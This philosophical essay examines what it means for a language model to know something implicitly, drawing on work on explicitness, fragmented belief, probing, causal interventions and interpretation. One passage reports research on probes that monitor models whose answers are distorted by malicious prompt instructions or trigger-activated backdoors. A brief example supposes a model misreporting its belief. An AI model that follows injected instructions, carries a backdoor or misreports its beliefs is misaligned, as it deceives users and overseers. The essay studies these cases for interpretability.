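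In a 1990 paper quoted in Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that explicitness is more a matter of how quickly a system can get at information than of how the information is laid out. For example, "the fifth root of 3125" is a less explicit way to write 5 than the numeral "5", because the reader has to calculate. A reader who has memorised the powers of 5 only has to remember, so the same expression can be more explicit for one reader than for another.

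Kirsh required that a system be able to read an explicit symbol in constant time, meaning that the number of steps does not grow with the size of the input. Checking whether a decimal number is odd takes constant time, because only the last digit matters. Checking whether it is divisible by 3 takes more steps for longer numbers, because there are more digits to add. Robert Hadley replied that the condition is far too strict and would leave almost no sentence of ordinary language explicit, since longer sentences generally take more steps to understand.

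Setting a maximum length would allow sentences to meet the condition again, but the condition would then exclude almost nothing. Any procedure that always finishes takes at most some fixed number of steps on inputs below a fixed size. For example, finding the smallest prime factor of a number below 10,000 never takes more than 25 divisions, because there are only 25 primes below 100. To exclude more, someone would still have to decide how many steps are too many.

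Steiner objects that Kirsh and others with similar views confuse how a system stores information with what it can do with it. Part of the visual system may hold information in a distinct form that the rest of the mind cannot access, and Steiner would still call this information explicit. Emphasizing access also blurs the difference between a fact the system is using now and one it could use later. On his definition, a system represents something explicitly when it contains a distinct structure whose function at that moment is to carry that content. Such structures may share parts, but if exactly the same parts store several contents at once, none of those contents is explicit. *Explicitness with psychological ground* takes a middle position, keeping a condition on structure but treating explicitness as a matter of degree.

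Each of a language model's weights contributes to its handling of many facts, so on Steiner's definition the fact about Canberra is probably not explicit in the weights. It could be explicit in a hidden state once the model has read a question about Australia. The model's "core beliefs", and everything derived from them, would then depend on the prompt.

### Access that depends on the task

Robert Stalnaker started from the problem of logical omniscience, which arises in a theory that implies people know more than they do. The theory represents a person's beliefs as the set of possible worlds that, as far as the person is concerned, might be the actual one. The person believes whatever is true in all of these worlds. Anything a belief entails is also true in all of them, so the person believes every consequence of every belief, including all of mathematics.

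Part of Stalnaker's answer is that information can be accessible for some purposes and not for others. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, illustrate this with two phone books, one sorted by name and the other by number. Both contain the same listings, but only the second gives a quick answer to "Who has this number?" Memory can work the same way. Their character Jack, when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, says at once that she is his neighbour in apartment 23-H, but he can't come up with her name when asked who lives in 23-H. Elga and Rayo describe Jack with an access table, which lists the information available to him in each kind of situation. They argue that asking whether Jack simply believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H leads to a dilemma, because "yes" implies that he can answer both questions and "no" implies that he can answer neither.

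An access table doesn't record whether the information was stored in advance. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with a bookseller, whose customers may care only that a book ships quickly, not whether it came from a warehouse or a printer. Theorists then don't need to separate core beliefs from derived ones, but they must decide how finely to divide the situations. A table with a row for every wording of a question would only list Jack's responses without explaining them, while a table with overly broad rows would miss real differences. Elga and Rayo recommend a balance, and they leave open whether each person has one objectively correct table or whether tables are only models that theorists judge by their usefulness.

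Elga and Rayo develop the mathematics further in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021). In their model, a person has a separate set of degrees of belief for each choice situation, and "obvious" logical information becomes available in batches as attention shifts. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, finds such models promising but too simple. People can often combine two or three facts and act on the result but fail with seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that explains this. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes dividing beliefs into fragments from explaining limited access by how a mind processes its representations. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, combines a computational model of knowledge with the idea that mathematical ignorance concerns what sentences express.

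Schwarz also discusses divisibility by 3, and he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Schwitzgebel. He explained to his ten-year-old daughter why the rule works. A number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. He writes that she couldn't have said at any point that she hadn't known a step, so the explanation only made explicit what she had known all along. Schwitzgebel would presumably say that she had been disposed to believe the rule but did not yet believe it. The two could agree that she knew each step but hadn't combined them, and disagree only about whether that counts as knowing.

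### Does a system that stores 1591 know its prime factors?

Stalnaker used factoring as an example of limited access. Suppose a system stores the number 1591 in decimal digits. Its prime factors are 37 and 43. To find them by trial, the system can divide by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and the twelfth prime, 37, is the first to work. To check them once someone suggests them takes a single multiplication. Whether the system knows the factors depends on the account of knowledge and on how someone fills in the details:

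| Account | What someone has to specify | Does the system know that 1591 = 37 × 43? |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett's implicit representation | The logic | Yes, because it follows from arithmetic |
| Core and tacit beliefs | The time limit and the deriving mechanism | Yes if twelve divisions are swift for this system, otherwise no |
| Kirsh's explicitness | How many steps are too many, and for which system | Yes if it has memorised the factors, otherwise probably no |
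| Elga and Rayo's access tables | The task | Yes for checking the factors, perhaps not for finding them |

These differences become extreme with a larger number. If the system stores the product of two 300-digit primes, trial division would have to try more than 10²⁹⁶ smaller primes. Faster methods exist, but no known method would finish in a practical time on an ordinary computer. A laptop can check the right pair in a fraction of a second. The factors follow from the stored number just as strictly as 37 and 43 follow from 1591, so they are still implicit in it in Dennett's sense, but hardly anyone would say the system knows them.

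### One pass, many passes and an outside probe

A language model can derive an answer in a single forward pass, one run through all its layers. The number of layers is fixed, so the model takes the same number of sequential steps for an easy question as for a hard one. A longer prompt requires more computation, but each layer processes all positions in parallel. A single forward pass is the closest a transformer comes to Kirsh's constant time.

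A model that reasons in writing can do much more computation before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so it can store intermediate results in the text and build on them. To factor 1591, it could try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on until it reaches 37, even if it could not name the factors in one pass. A model whose immediate answer for Australia's capital is "Sydney" might recall that the country's Parliament House is in Canberra and correct itself.

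An outside probe is a third possible deriver. It takes some computation to run, and the researcher's choice of readout family determines how much usable information it can recover. But the account of tacit belief requires that the believer be able to do the deriving. If Cynthia's friend can work something out from what Cynthia has stored, that doesn't make it Cynthia's belief. A probe can still be evidence that the model has done part of a derivation, but it can't supply the missing steps for the model.

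### Are answers fixed before the reasoning begins?

The choice between one pass and many would rarely matter if a model's reasoning usually ended at the answer it would have given immediately. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to predict news events. Most prompts in their main test included relevant news articles. The researchers ran each question ten times with reasoning and ten times without. To prevent reasoning, they inserted an empty reasoning section and the start of an answer, so the model had to answer at once.

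The immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67 percent of the 302 main test questions, and on 64 and 56 percent of two sets of questions unlike the training data. The model's stated confidence was also similar with and without reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test), and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4 percent of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72 percent of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement may be random, since when a smaller model from the same family reasoned about each question repeatedly, at most 66 percent of its answers agreed with its most common answer.

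Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model has mostly chosen its forecast before it reasons, but this result is likely with forecasting questions. When the model's immediate answer was wrong, the right one was usually missing from its candidate answers, which suggests that the model lacked the information and could not have derived the answer in any number of steps. Factoring 1591 is different because the model has all the information it needs and only has to work through the steps.

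The researchers also trained probes on an 8-billion-parameter version of the model. A probe that read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, predicted whether the eventual forecast would be right with an AUROC of about 0.76, meaning it scored a random correct forecast above a random incorrect one about 76 percent of the time. The confidence the model stated after reasoning predicted this about equally well. This shows that the hidden states already contained information about how likely the model was to be right, but not that they contained the answer.

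Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, studied questions that do call for derivation. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, 352 arithmetic problems. Most asked whether the sum of four numbers was even, and the rest asked whether one sum was larger than another. The model had to write out its working on separate lines before a final "yes" or "no". At every token before that verdict, the researchers computed how strongly the model leaned towards each answer:

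δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

P(yes) is the probability the model gives to finishing with a "yes" verdict at that point, in any of several specified wordings, and P(no) is the same for "no". The model counted as committed from the first token at which δ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2 (about 88 percent confidence), provided that it never switched sides afterwards. The lead is the number of tokens between that point and the verdict. A simple rule that stopped at the first strong and apparently steady leaning nearly always stopped at the very start of the response.

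| Problem | Tokens before the verdict | Lead in tokens, main run | Lead in tokens, stricter rerun | Early leaning matches final answer (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 | 52 |
| The same, with a reworded prompt | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 | 52 |
| The same, with other words for "yes" and "no" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 | 51 |
| Which sum is larger? | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 | 95 |

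On both kinds of problem, the model leaned strongly towards one answer from the start. On the even-or-odd problems, this early leaning predicted the final answer no better than a coin toss, so the model worked out the answer while writing out the sums rather than from the prompt alone. When the model compared two sums, its early leaning nearly always matched its final answer. But 16 percent of those final answers were wrong in the main run, and the early leaning had matched most of the wrong ones too.

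The leads are harder to interpret. They were much shorter in the rerun, which used templates designed to make every answer easy to detect. In the main even-or-odd template, the model also writes "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict, so a lead of a few tokens may mean only that the model has already stated its conclusion in other words.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well an outside readout, a linear one applied to the hidden states at layer 21, could recover δ. Its correlation with δ was about 0.95 when they trained and tested it on the same kind of prompt, but fell to 0.44 when they trained it on the other versions of the even-or-odd problem and tested it on the reworded prompt. The model's own leaning was available throughout, but the readout trained on other versions recovered it only partly.

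### The model's own computing budget

The model's available computation is an attractive limit on implicit knowledge because it does not depend on the observer. The architecture fixes the number of layers in a forward pass, so a researcher can ask what the model can work out in one pass without choosing a family of probes. The limit sensibly includes simple consequences of what the model represents and excludes the factors of a 600-digit number. It also allows for differences between models, because a deeper network may be able to take more steps, much as some people can do more arithmetic in their heads.

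But one pass is an odd boundary for knowledge. If "Canberra" is two tokens long, the model needs two passes to name the city. People usually count as knowing things that take them a few seconds to recall or work out, however many neural steps that takes. A more generous limit would include written reasoning, but the architecture doesn't determine how much. Developers and users decide how long a model may reason, so a model with the same weights could count as knowing the factors of 1591 under one setting but not under another. With a long enough limit, Schwitzgebel's objection about 112 applies again, because the model would count as knowing everything it could eventually calculate.

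Setting a budget also doesn't specify which task the model must do to show its knowledge. In a single pass, a model might confirm that 37 × 43 is 1591 but fail to name the factors of 1591, just as Jack can connect a name with an apartment in only one direction. Once a researcher specifies the model, the prompt, the question and the budget, there is a definite fact about whether the model produces the answer. The choice of budget makes no difference when one pass and long reasoning give the same answer, as they did on most of the forecasting questions. It does make a difference for even and odd sums, where whether the model "already knew" the answer before working it out depends on which budget the speaker has in mind.

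Even a fully specified budget determines only what the model could derive. For example, a model might be able to connect Parliament House to Canberra in one pass when a prompt mentions the building, but never make that connection when asked for the capital of Australia.

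## The view that the model's own use settles what it knows

On another account, what a model knows depends on what it does with its information, not on what it could derive from it. A language model's later layers already serve as a readout of its hidden states. Researchers don't choose this readout, and the model's answers depend on it. On this view, the model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia if its later layers use that information. If only a probe can use it, the model doesn't know it, however accurate the probe is.

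### The chess program and its queen

Dennett heard a chess programmer say of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped predict the program's play, since opponents could usually count on chasing its queen around the board, but nothing in the program had that content. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asks what could make the remark appropriate and describes several ways a system can have information that it doesn't represent.

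Control-implicit information lies in the order of a program's steps. Suppose a program that diagnoses faulty circuits always checks the power supply before the capacitors. When it reaches the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is fine, even if nothing in its memory records this. Similarly, a chess program might consider its least valuable pieces first and move on to the queen only if it finds no good move for them. If it rates moves by aggressiveness, few early moves will score well, and it will turn to the queen too soon.

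Domain-implicit information depends on the system's surroundings. Cummins imagines directions to his house that use only left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses. They lead to the right place, but nobody could work out where he lives without following them or tracing them on a map. Nor could a reader who also had directions to Paul's house tell whether the two men live in the same place. In the chess case, the program might have weak tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents might respond in ways that draw out its queen. The early queen moves would then result from both the program's tactics and its opponents' responses.

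A program could also contain an instruction to deploy the queen early. Cummins says even this program doesn't believe it should, because it executes the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it builds a record of them that, unlike its instructions, it can use as a premise in reasoning and, if it can learn, check against evidence.

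By this standard, producing the right answer is not enough for knowledge. A language model might complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" through a mechanism that responds only to that phrase. To count as knowledge, the information would also have to help the model answer other questions, such as where foreign countries keep their embassies in Australia. The model would also have to stop relying on it when a prompt describes a future in which the government has moved to Perth.

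Dennett's example also counts against an assumption behind much interpretability research, that a network represents everything it works with as features, which are meaningful directions in its hidden states. If that were so, a long enough list of features would describe everything the model knows. But a chess engine such as AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a search through many continuations favoured it. Researchers could find a variable that records the preference but none that records the reason, because the reason lies in the search as a whole. Adding representations doesn't remove the need for this kind of know-how. An engine that stores a picture of the board still has to choose a move from the picture, and if it did so by consulting another representation, it would then have to choose a move from that one. So a fact may shape the model's behaviour even if researchers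 find no feature for it.

### One cause behind many answers

Cummins would call such know-how information, but not knowledge. Martin Davies gave a more permissive account in 1990, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies it to language models. For Davies, tacit knowledge of a rule takes more than conforming to the rule but less than representing it explicitly. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform equally well to a rule about pointed and floppy ears and to one about slitted and round pupils, so its conformity doesn't settle which rule guides it. Tacit knowledge of a rule requires a structure inside the network that is a common cause of all the transitions that fit the rule.

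Budding illustrates this with a network that reads prompts about landmarks and outputs "Paris" or "Berlin". If a single component handles all the Eiffel Tower prompts that lead to "Paris", the network can have tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. If it has a separate mechanism for each prompt, it has only memorised a list. An intervention can distinguish the two networks even if they give identical answers, because changing the shared component changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while changing one of the separate mechanisms changes only one. Budding uses this to reply to an objection from Quine, who asked how anyone could know which of several sets of grammatical rules guides a speaker if they all fit what the speaker says.

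Davies set two further conditions. The network's inputs and outputs must have meanings, which Budding thinks text satisfies. Inputs with similar meanings must also share some physical property that sends them to the common cause. Davies thought neural networks fail this condition, because their pattern of activity for "coffee" is different in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns only need to be close together, as they are in language models, which give similar words similar vectors. But closeness doesn't guarantee that two inputs go through the same mechanism, so the argument still depends on interventions.

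For these, Budding turns to experiments from 2022 by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They corrupted a model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. MLPs in the middle layers mattered most. They then edited the weights of one of these MLPs so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit usually changed the model's responses to paraphrases too and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged.

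In 2023, however, Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits in other layers worked about as well. A successful edit shows that the paraphrases all pass through the edited layer, but not that the layer held the original fact. Budding acknowledges this and adds that a common cause might extend over several layers or share neurons with other facts.

Davies's condition always concerns a particular pattern of inputs and outputs. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention the "reversal curse", in which a model handles a statement of the form "A is B" but fails with "B is A". Such a model might have a common cause behind its answers to every phrasing of "What is Australia's capital?", but no common cause that also covers questions about which country has Canberra as its capital. Both would be facts about the model, whichever probe a researcher prefers. But "the model knows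 that Canberra is the capital" doesn't specify whether it refers to the narrower pattern or the wider one.

### Criteria for representation and belief

Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria in 2023 for deciding whether part of a language model represents a property. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) restate them in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A pattern of activity must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Goldstein and Levinstein give an example of the second criterion. After "I ate these", a model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". If a researcher finds the pattern that marks "these" as plural and edits it to singular, "apple" should become the more likely word.

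*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts something close to the information and use criteria but drops Harding's misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success or failure by themselves. It also objects that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a task, which suits her practical aims but not a general theory of representation. This objection matters for latent knowledge because a direction in the hidden states might determine whether a model calls "Canberra is the capital of Australia" true, yet have no effect on its answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" On Harding's criteria, the model would represent the fact for the first task but not for the second.

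Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out criteria for belief in particular:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about questions on which the model should have true beliefs |
| Coherence | It treats rephrasings alike, gives a statement and its negation opposite values, and extends to combinations such as "A and B" |
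| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works across subjects, such as cities and numbers |
| Use | The model draws on the representation, in the way it would draw on a belief, to decide what to output |

A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and no single criterion is enough. For instance, an accuracy test can't distinguish "true" from "believed by most Westerners" if the two coincide on every statement in the test, and a probe that passes may still fail when the statements contain "not". Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity because researchers could do little with a representation they had to look for in a different place for every sentence. They accept that better tools could make the same model look more uniform. Their standard for belief therefore depends partly on what researchers can measure, as well as on what the model uses.

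They also explain why use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. True beliefs help a model whether it aims to inform people or deceive them, but the text it produces will differ, so a researcher needs some idea of what the model is trying to do. In one example, a model is told that it is raining and must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it choose the newspaper, that is evidence that the model uses the representation. Even then, the model might accept the claim about umbrellas only for the sake of the conversation.

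### How researchers test for use

A probe may succeed because it has learned to compute the answer itself, so researchers need a separate test of whether the model uses the information. Nanda and colleagues ran such a test on OthelloGPT. They edited the model's internal representation of the board, and its predicted moves changed to match the edited board.

Another kind of test erases a property from a model's hidden states and measures how the model's predictions change. A common way to erase a property is to train a linear classifier to detect it, delete the direction the classifier relies on, and repeat until linear classifiers do no better than guessing. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes information such as parts of speech from BERT's hidden states and passes what remains to the layer that predicts words. It finds that a probe can read a property well even when the model doesn't use that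 property for its predictions.

This procedure leaves non-linear information in place. In the earlier example of a proposition that is true when a × b = 1, linear classifiers find nothing to delete, but the next layer could still multiply the two numbers. So the model may still use the property even if its predictions stay the same after erasure. A change in predictions doesn't prove that the model uses the property either, because the deleted directions may have carried other information. Researchers can check for this by deleting the same number of random directions.

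Patching copies a hidden state from one prompt into the model's processing of another. If a researcher copies a state from "The capital of France is" into "The capital of Australia is" and the model answers "Paris", the copied state contained something that the later layers use. Copying a whole state requires no theory of how the model encodes facts, but it transfers everything in the state. Steering is more selective because it moves a state along a single direction. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked models whether statements were true, shifted the models' hidden states along a candidate truth direction, and checked whether the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed accordingly.

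Researchers can also trace the intermediate steps between a model's input and its output. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work from 2025 that did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model answers some questions by combining facts that it stores separately. This comes close to meeting Cummins's requirement that a system be able to use what it knows as a premise.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, base their readout on a mechanism inside the model. When a text says that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, the model has to keep track of who has which job. Their method first identifies names and occupations from the hidden states at each token. It then pairs them using a binding subspace, a set of directions in which the states for "Greg" and "nurse" are similar and those for "Greg" and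 "physicist" are not. This produces propositions such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). They trained the probes only on simple English templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) studies a similar subspace for relations. This subspace keeps its structure when the sentences are reordered. Its position changes with the context, but the change is regular, so a probe can correct for it.

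Feng and colleagues also tested cases in which malicious instructions in the prompt, backdoors activated by a trigger, or gender stereotypes lead a model to contradict the text it has read. The decoded propositions still matched the text. If a malicious instruction makes the model call Greg a physicist when the text gives him a different job, the decoded proposition about his job evidently does not determine that answer. It may still determine the model's answers to ordinary prompts. Someone who defines knowledge by use therefore has to decide whether the model must use the information on this occasion or only in general. The general version fits ordinary speech better, because a person who blurts out the wrong phone number may still know the right one.

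### A model that answers unanswerable questions

An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, shows how much the result can depend on the test. It used 3,369 questions from the SelfAware dataset. About 30 percent of them have no definite answer, for example because they ask for opinions or predictions or contradict themselves. A linear probe on the model's layer 15 hidden state at the end of each question distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of question) of 97.4 percent. But the model abstained on only 24.4 percent of the unanswerable questions.

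It is tempting to conclude that the model knows when a question has no answer and answers anyway. The full results don't support this. The last column shows the average position of the hidden states along a line from "unanswerable" (negative) to "answerable" (positive):

| Question | Model's response | Number of questions | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Answered | 1,696 | +1.43 |
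| Answerable | Abstained | 641 | +1.56 |
| Unanswerable | Answered | 780 | −1.82 |
| Unanswerable | Abstained | 252 | −1.47 |

The model abstained on 27.4 percent of the answerable questions, slightly more than on the unanswerable ones. Among the unanswerable questions, those it answered were further towards the "unanswerable" end of the direction than those it declined. If the model used this direction to decide when to abstain, both results should have been the opposite. The hidden states meet Harding's information criterion, but these results give no evidence that the model uses the information to decide when to abstain.

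The probe may have detected the style or subject of a question rather than whether it was answerable, because SelfAware's answerable questions came from existing quizzes, while its unanswerable ones were assembled specially. The model might also use the information in some other way. For example, it could respond to a question of taste by describing several opinions, which requires recognising the kind of question but may count as answering it. Another small language model classified the responses, and people checked only 15 of its judgements.

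No one intervened on the direction in this experiment, so it remains unclear whether the model uses it. A researcher could push the hidden states towards "unanswerable", then measure how often the model abstains and how it replies when asked whether the question has a definite answer. If only the replies changed, the model would use the information to describe questions but not to decide whether to answer them. Someone who holds that knowledge is relative to a task could accept that result, but a single verdict on what the model knows would require deciding which task matters more.

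### Causal tests with unrestricted maps

The causal tests described so far assume that researchers know which part of a hidden state to change. Geiger and colleagues make this assumption explicit using causal abstraction, a theory of when a detailed system carries out a simpler algorithm. A researcher chooses a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. The network implements the algorithm under that map if matching interventions on both have matching effects.

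One of their examples is a task with two pairs of objects. The correct output is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and compares the results. Suppose the left pair is two squares and the right pair is a circle and a triangle, so the output is "no". If a researcher replaces the left result with one from an input whose left pair doesn't match, the algorithm outputs "yes". To make the same change in a network, the researcher uses the map to convert the hidden state into new coordinates, swaps in the other input's values for the coordinates assigned to the left result, converts the state back, and lets the network finish. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

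The choice of map can decide the outcome, because a suitable map can let a result pass a test of use even when a circuit never uses it. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that stores only two intermediate results: whether the left pair matches (L) and the final answer (A). It computes A directly from the four objects and never uses L, so changing L alone doesn't affect the output. The circuit doesn't store whether the right pair matches (R), but a map can recover it from L and A, because R is true exactly when they are equal. Suppose all four objects are the same, so L, R and A are all true. To make L false while keeping R true under this map, the researcher must also make A false. The output then changes as the natural algorithm predicts, but only because the researcher has changed the stored answer.

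Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this problem. If researchers may use any invertible map within each layer, a network matches any algorithm for its task, provided that five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same hidden state.
- For every possible output, each layer has some hidden state that leads to it.
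- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to line up with the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem supports the second condition for language models, so a complicated enough map can recover the input and look up the value that any algorithm would give each of its variables. The third condition lets the map convert an altered set of values back into a hidden state that leads to the predicted output. Such a map works like the readout that recovers the prompt and looks up the answer in an atlas, but it can also write its result back into the network. Pimentel, who argued in 2020 for using the most powerful probes, co-authored the proof.

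A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps and tested them on new examples. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm they tested starts by determining the order in which the names appear. Among the Pythia models, a family of small language models, those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task, and those with 31 million and 70 million did not. But non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex enough map gave almost perfect results throughout training.

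Trained maps have limits. In the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that stores the whole first object before computing the answer. Even non-linear maps reached only about 50 percent, which the researchers attribute to the maps' limited capacity. But for the algorithm that compares the two pairs, a non-linear map reached more than 80 percent on a network with random weights. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network learned the algorithm.

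### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Geiger and colleagues define what it is for a network to implement an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps, usually linear ones. Linear maps exclude the circuit example. If 1 stands for true and −1 for false, R is the product of L and A, which no linear map can compute. Linear maps are still flexible enough to be useful. In a network trained on the task with two pairs, earlier researchers couldn't match individual neurons to the algorithm's variables, but rotating the space of hidden states, which is a linear map, was enough to find them.

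Sutter and colleagues' own results also favour linear maps. On the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their scores rose roughly as the model's performance did. A test with linear maps can therefore distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't. Researchers could require the same of any other class of maps by testing it on an untrained copy of the network, similar to how they use control tasks for probes.

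This comparison rules out maps that are too powerful, but it doesn't show that linear maps are powerful enough. Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, can store a list of symbols in a non-linear format, but Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no one had found a non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence for non-linear encoding in neural networks. If they are right, a test restricted to linear maps could miss a fact that a model uses.

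The model's later layers determine exactly what output follows from each hidden state, and a researcher can observe this without any map by patching whole states. But a hidden state contains more than the fact in question. To say that the later layers used the information that Canberra is the capital, someone must decide which changes to the state count as changing only that information. The later layers don't determine which maps to allow, so researchers still have to choose a readout when they interpret their interventions, even though the view removes that choice at the point where the model produces its answer.

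The choice between linear and more complex maps may not matter much in practice when a linear test succeeds. If a linear direction changes the answers to many questions about Australia's capital, leaves other answers unchanged, and has no counterpart in an untrained copy of the model, a defender of more complex maps has little reason to dispute the result. The choice matters more when linear tests fail and a more complex map succeeds. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match.

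It is also difficult to establish when a model has made an error. A network might match a simple algorithm on every input except one, where it treats two different shapes as the same. Geiger and colleagues note that a slightly longer algorithm, with the exception written in, fits the network perfectly. Under that algorithm, the network has made no mistake in carrying out its procedure. To say that it misrepresented the shapes, researchers have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. Similarly, a model that names every capital correctly except Australia's might be misapplying a general procedure for finding capitals, or correctly following one that lists Sydney for Australia. Geiger and colleagues suggest choosing the description that is simpler and predicts more, so whether the model counts as mistaken depends on which description better explains its behaviour as a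 whole.

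## The view that beliefs are fixed by interpreting behaviour as a whole

Some philosophers hold that a system has whatever beliefs are part of the best overall explanation of its behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a recent version from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On that version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. If this view is right, no single hidden state or probe could show that a model believes Canberra is the capital of Australia, because whether it does depends on what best explains all of its behaviour.

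The view grew out of a thought experiment of Quine's. A linguist visits speakers of an entirely unfamiliar language and hears them say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "rabbit part" fits the same occasions, since nobody sees a rabbit without seeing parts of one. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask longer questions, but only after deciding how to translate the rest of the language, and a different decision there can make "rabbit part" fit the answers too.

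In Davidson's 1973 version, which he called radical interpretation, the interpreter has to work out both what speakers believe and what their words mean, and each depends on the other. If a man utters a certain sentence whenever it rains, the sentence probably means that it is raining, but only if he has noticed the rain. To get started, the interpreter follows the principle of charity and assumes that speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent.

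David Lewis restated the problem a year later with an imaginary man, Karl. The task is to work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words from all the physical facts about him. Chalmers points out that Lewis allows facts about what goes on inside Karl, whereas Davidson allows only behaviour. For a language model, the corresponding facts would include its weights, hidden states, inputs and outputs. Lewis's version therefore allows probes, but it treats their results, like the model's answers, as evidence for an overall interpretation.

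### When interpretations tie

Interpreters have to work out beliefs and desires together, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. Smolin and Wilder ask how to interpret a model that gives an event a 60 percent chance but rejects a bet on it at 2 to 1. If the bet wins 2 points when the event happens and loses 1 point when it doesn't, its expected value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, so the refusal looks irrational. One interpreter could say that the model misreports its belief and really puts the chance below one third, where the bet stops being worth taking. Another could say that the model really believes the chance is 60 percent but minds losing a point more than three times as much as it likes winning one.

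More evidence would help. If the model also refuses good bets on coin tosses, the second interpretation looks better. But if Quine and Davidson are right about indeterminacy, some interpretations would remain tied even given all possible evidence, and there would be a fact about what the speaker believes only where the best interpretations agree.

### In-between cases

When two interpretations fit the behaviour equally well, each still gives a definite answer. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes cases with no yes-or-no answer even without a rival interpretation. He compares beliefs to character traits. A hot-tempered person tends to respond angrily to small provocations and to cool off slowly after a fight, and having the trait is just fitting this pattern well enough.

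Believing that there is beer in the fridge likewise means fitting a pattern of dispositions. A believer tends to say so when asked, to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, to be surprised if there is none, and to conclude that there is something in the fridge. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Someone with all of them has the belief and someone with none lacks it, but whether someone with only some of them has it depends on how many she has, how central those are, and what the person ascribing the belief needs to know.

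A language model might name Canberra when asked for Australia's capital, and correctly place foreign embassies there, yet plan a visit to the national parliament around a flight to Sydney and a hotel beside the Opera House. Researchers who agreed on what the model would do in these and all other situations would find no further fact about whether it believes that Canberra is the capital, and could disagree only about how to use the word "believes".

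Some departures from the pattern don't count against ascribing a belief. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Joe is so stingy with his beer that he won't admit to having any. This would be a reason to doubt that he knows the beer is there only if he understood the question and had no wish to mislead. Similarly, a language model's answer of "Sydney" can be excused if the model is playing a character who mixes up the two cities. Schwitzgebel doubts that any explicit rule separates excusable departures from those that count, so ascribing beliefs takes judgement even for someone who knows all the behaviour.

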